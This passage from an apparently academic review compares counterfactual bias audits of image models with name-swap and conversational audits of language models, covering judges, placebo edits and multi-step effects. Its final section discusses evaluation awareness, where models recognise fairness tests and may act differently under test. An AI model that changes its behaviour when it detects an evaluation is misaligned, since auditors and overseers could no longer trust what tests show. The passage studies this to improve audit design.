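The third reason is that image audits have shown that edits can change more than the intended feature. In the CounterFace study, another attribute had changed in more than half of the face edits that seemed successful, and counting those pairs would have raised the measured error rates. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring applications, applicants with Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But those names had ended up on weaker applications,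 with an average rating of 2.96 against 3.39 before the rewording. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

Ding and colleagues say that tests which edit only text don't need the kind of verification that edited pictures do. This is true of the words, since a computer can confirm that only the name has changed, and there are no shifted shadows or generator traces to check for. But a name can suggest social class or a foreign background as well as race, much as an image editor can add make-up when it lengthens hair. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they can't separate these associations.

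They also didn't measure whether each model read the names as intended, so a model that missed the cue would look unbiased. Cultural Counterfactuals had this problem with pictures, and found a pattern in salaries only after excluding models that couldn't recognise the countries. To check this for names, researchers could ask the model, in a separate session, what background it would guess for each one, as Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago.

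Conversations differ from pictures in four ways that could weaken the comparison.

### No fixed right answer

A request for advice can have many good answers, whereas a picture of a cow has a correct label. Audits that ask for a salary guess from a portrait avoid the need for a single correct answer by requiring equal treatment, as do name audits. Gao and colleagues count a gap in either direction as a failure, so they don't have to decide which applicants deserve an interview.

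Equal treatment works as a standard only for details that should make no difference. Both answers in a pair could be flattering or misleading, so comparing them isn't enough, and Petri uses a model to judge each one. The choice of judge may affect the results, as it did in the image audit by Ding and colleagues, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's score depended more on the choice of judge than on the choice of image editor.

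Matched pairs reduce the effect of a judge's errors. If a judge scores both answers too harshly by the same amount, the difference between their scores is unaffected. The difference will still be biased if the judge reacts to the edited detail itself, so an auditor who changes a name should remove the name from the transcript before the judge reads it.

### One word can change the meaning

An auditor's edit can change the correct answer. If a user asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug and the auditor changes "I am a nurse" to "I am fifteen", the assistant should probably answer differently. Image edits can also change the correct label, as when LANCE turned a typewriter into a stapler but kept the label "space bar".

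An edit is more likely to change the correct answer in text than in a photograph. A photograph's label usually depends on one object, which an editor can leave alone, but almost any sentence in a conversation may affect what a good answer would be. The check that Prabhu and colleagues used on pictures still works. Before seeing the model's answers, people can read both versions of the prompt and say whether the same response would suit both. Because an edit can go wrong in so many ways, it makes sense to check every pair rather than a sample of 50.

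Harmless rewording can also change an answer, as Yang, Levy and colleagues found with medical questions, so text audits need placebo edits as much as image audits do.

### Behaviour over many steps

Most image audits record one answer to each picture, so they offer little guidance on behaviour that develops over time. Small effects can build up over a long task. If an assistant has a 1% chance of making a serious error at each step for one user and a 1.5% chance for another, the chance of at least one error over 30 steps is 26% for the first user and 36% for the second. An audit of 1,000 single steps for each user would find about 10 errors for the first and 15 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

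The effect may also enter at an early step that nobody looks at. A hiring system may use a language model's summary of a résumé in place of the original. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) changed the names on 1,073 invented résumés and examined nearly a million summaries of them. It found that the names mainly affected how the summaries evaluated the applicant. An auditor who compared only the final decisions could miss this, or could detect a difference without learning where it arose.

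In a Petri audit, changing one word at the start also changes everything that follows, because the auditor model responds to what the target says. After a few turns, the two conversations may have little in common. Letting both conversations run, as in a world-level counterfactual, shows the word's total effect, including the changes it causes in later messages. Keeping the later messages the same in both versions, as in an image-level counterfactual, shows the effect of the word alone, but some of those messages may no longer make sense.

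Petri's auditor can normally return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different message, so two branches can share a history. An auditor could use this to change one message and compare what follows. Each branch would have to run many times, because the target's answers vary even when the input is identical.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. *Audit tools of the trade* calls it a growing concern as models become more capable. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided a similar problem by removing the sender's details from their faxes.

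Vohra and Ravikiran measured how often models recognise a test by showing each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asking what the request was for. Some requests had asked for a ranking of four identical applications under names that suggested four different races. The models always identified these as fairness tests when choosing from a list of purposes, and did so 89% of the time when answering in their own words. They also ranked the four applicants as equal every time, so the test revealed nothing about their preferences.

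The models also ranked all four applicants as equal when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which is a reasonable answer for otherwise identical applications. They called these requests fairness tests just as often, so Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of identical content. The results therefore do not establish that the models were hiding a bias.

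They also ran a disguised version, in which the applications differed in quality and the names were balanced across them over many requests. The models never ranked these applicants as equal, and only 2% of the descriptions they wrote of the requests mentioned a fairness test. But when the models chose a description from a list, they labelled 70% of the disguised requests as fairness tests, along with 74% of the placebos, in which all the names came from the same group. The list seems to have suggested the answer. Even the descriptions in the models' own words show only what a model writes about a request, which may differ from what influenced it at the time.

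Weaker versions of this problem occur in image audits. The classifiers that Hirota and colleagues trained reacted to traces of repainting, though this doesn't mean that they recognised a test. The forced choices used by Chen and colleagues are closer, because two versions of one photograph make a test as obvious as four identical applications do, and some of the refusals may have been responses to the obvious test. Showing one picture at a time, mixed with unrelated photographs, would disguise the test better.

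*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes an attempt to make Petri's invented situations more convincing. Other researchers have given the auditor model outside material to draw on, but *Audit tools of the trade* reports that the material an automated auditor receives can affect the behaviour it elicits. Someone comparing two models therefore has to give the auditor the same material for both, or a difference between the audits may be mistaken for a difference between the models.
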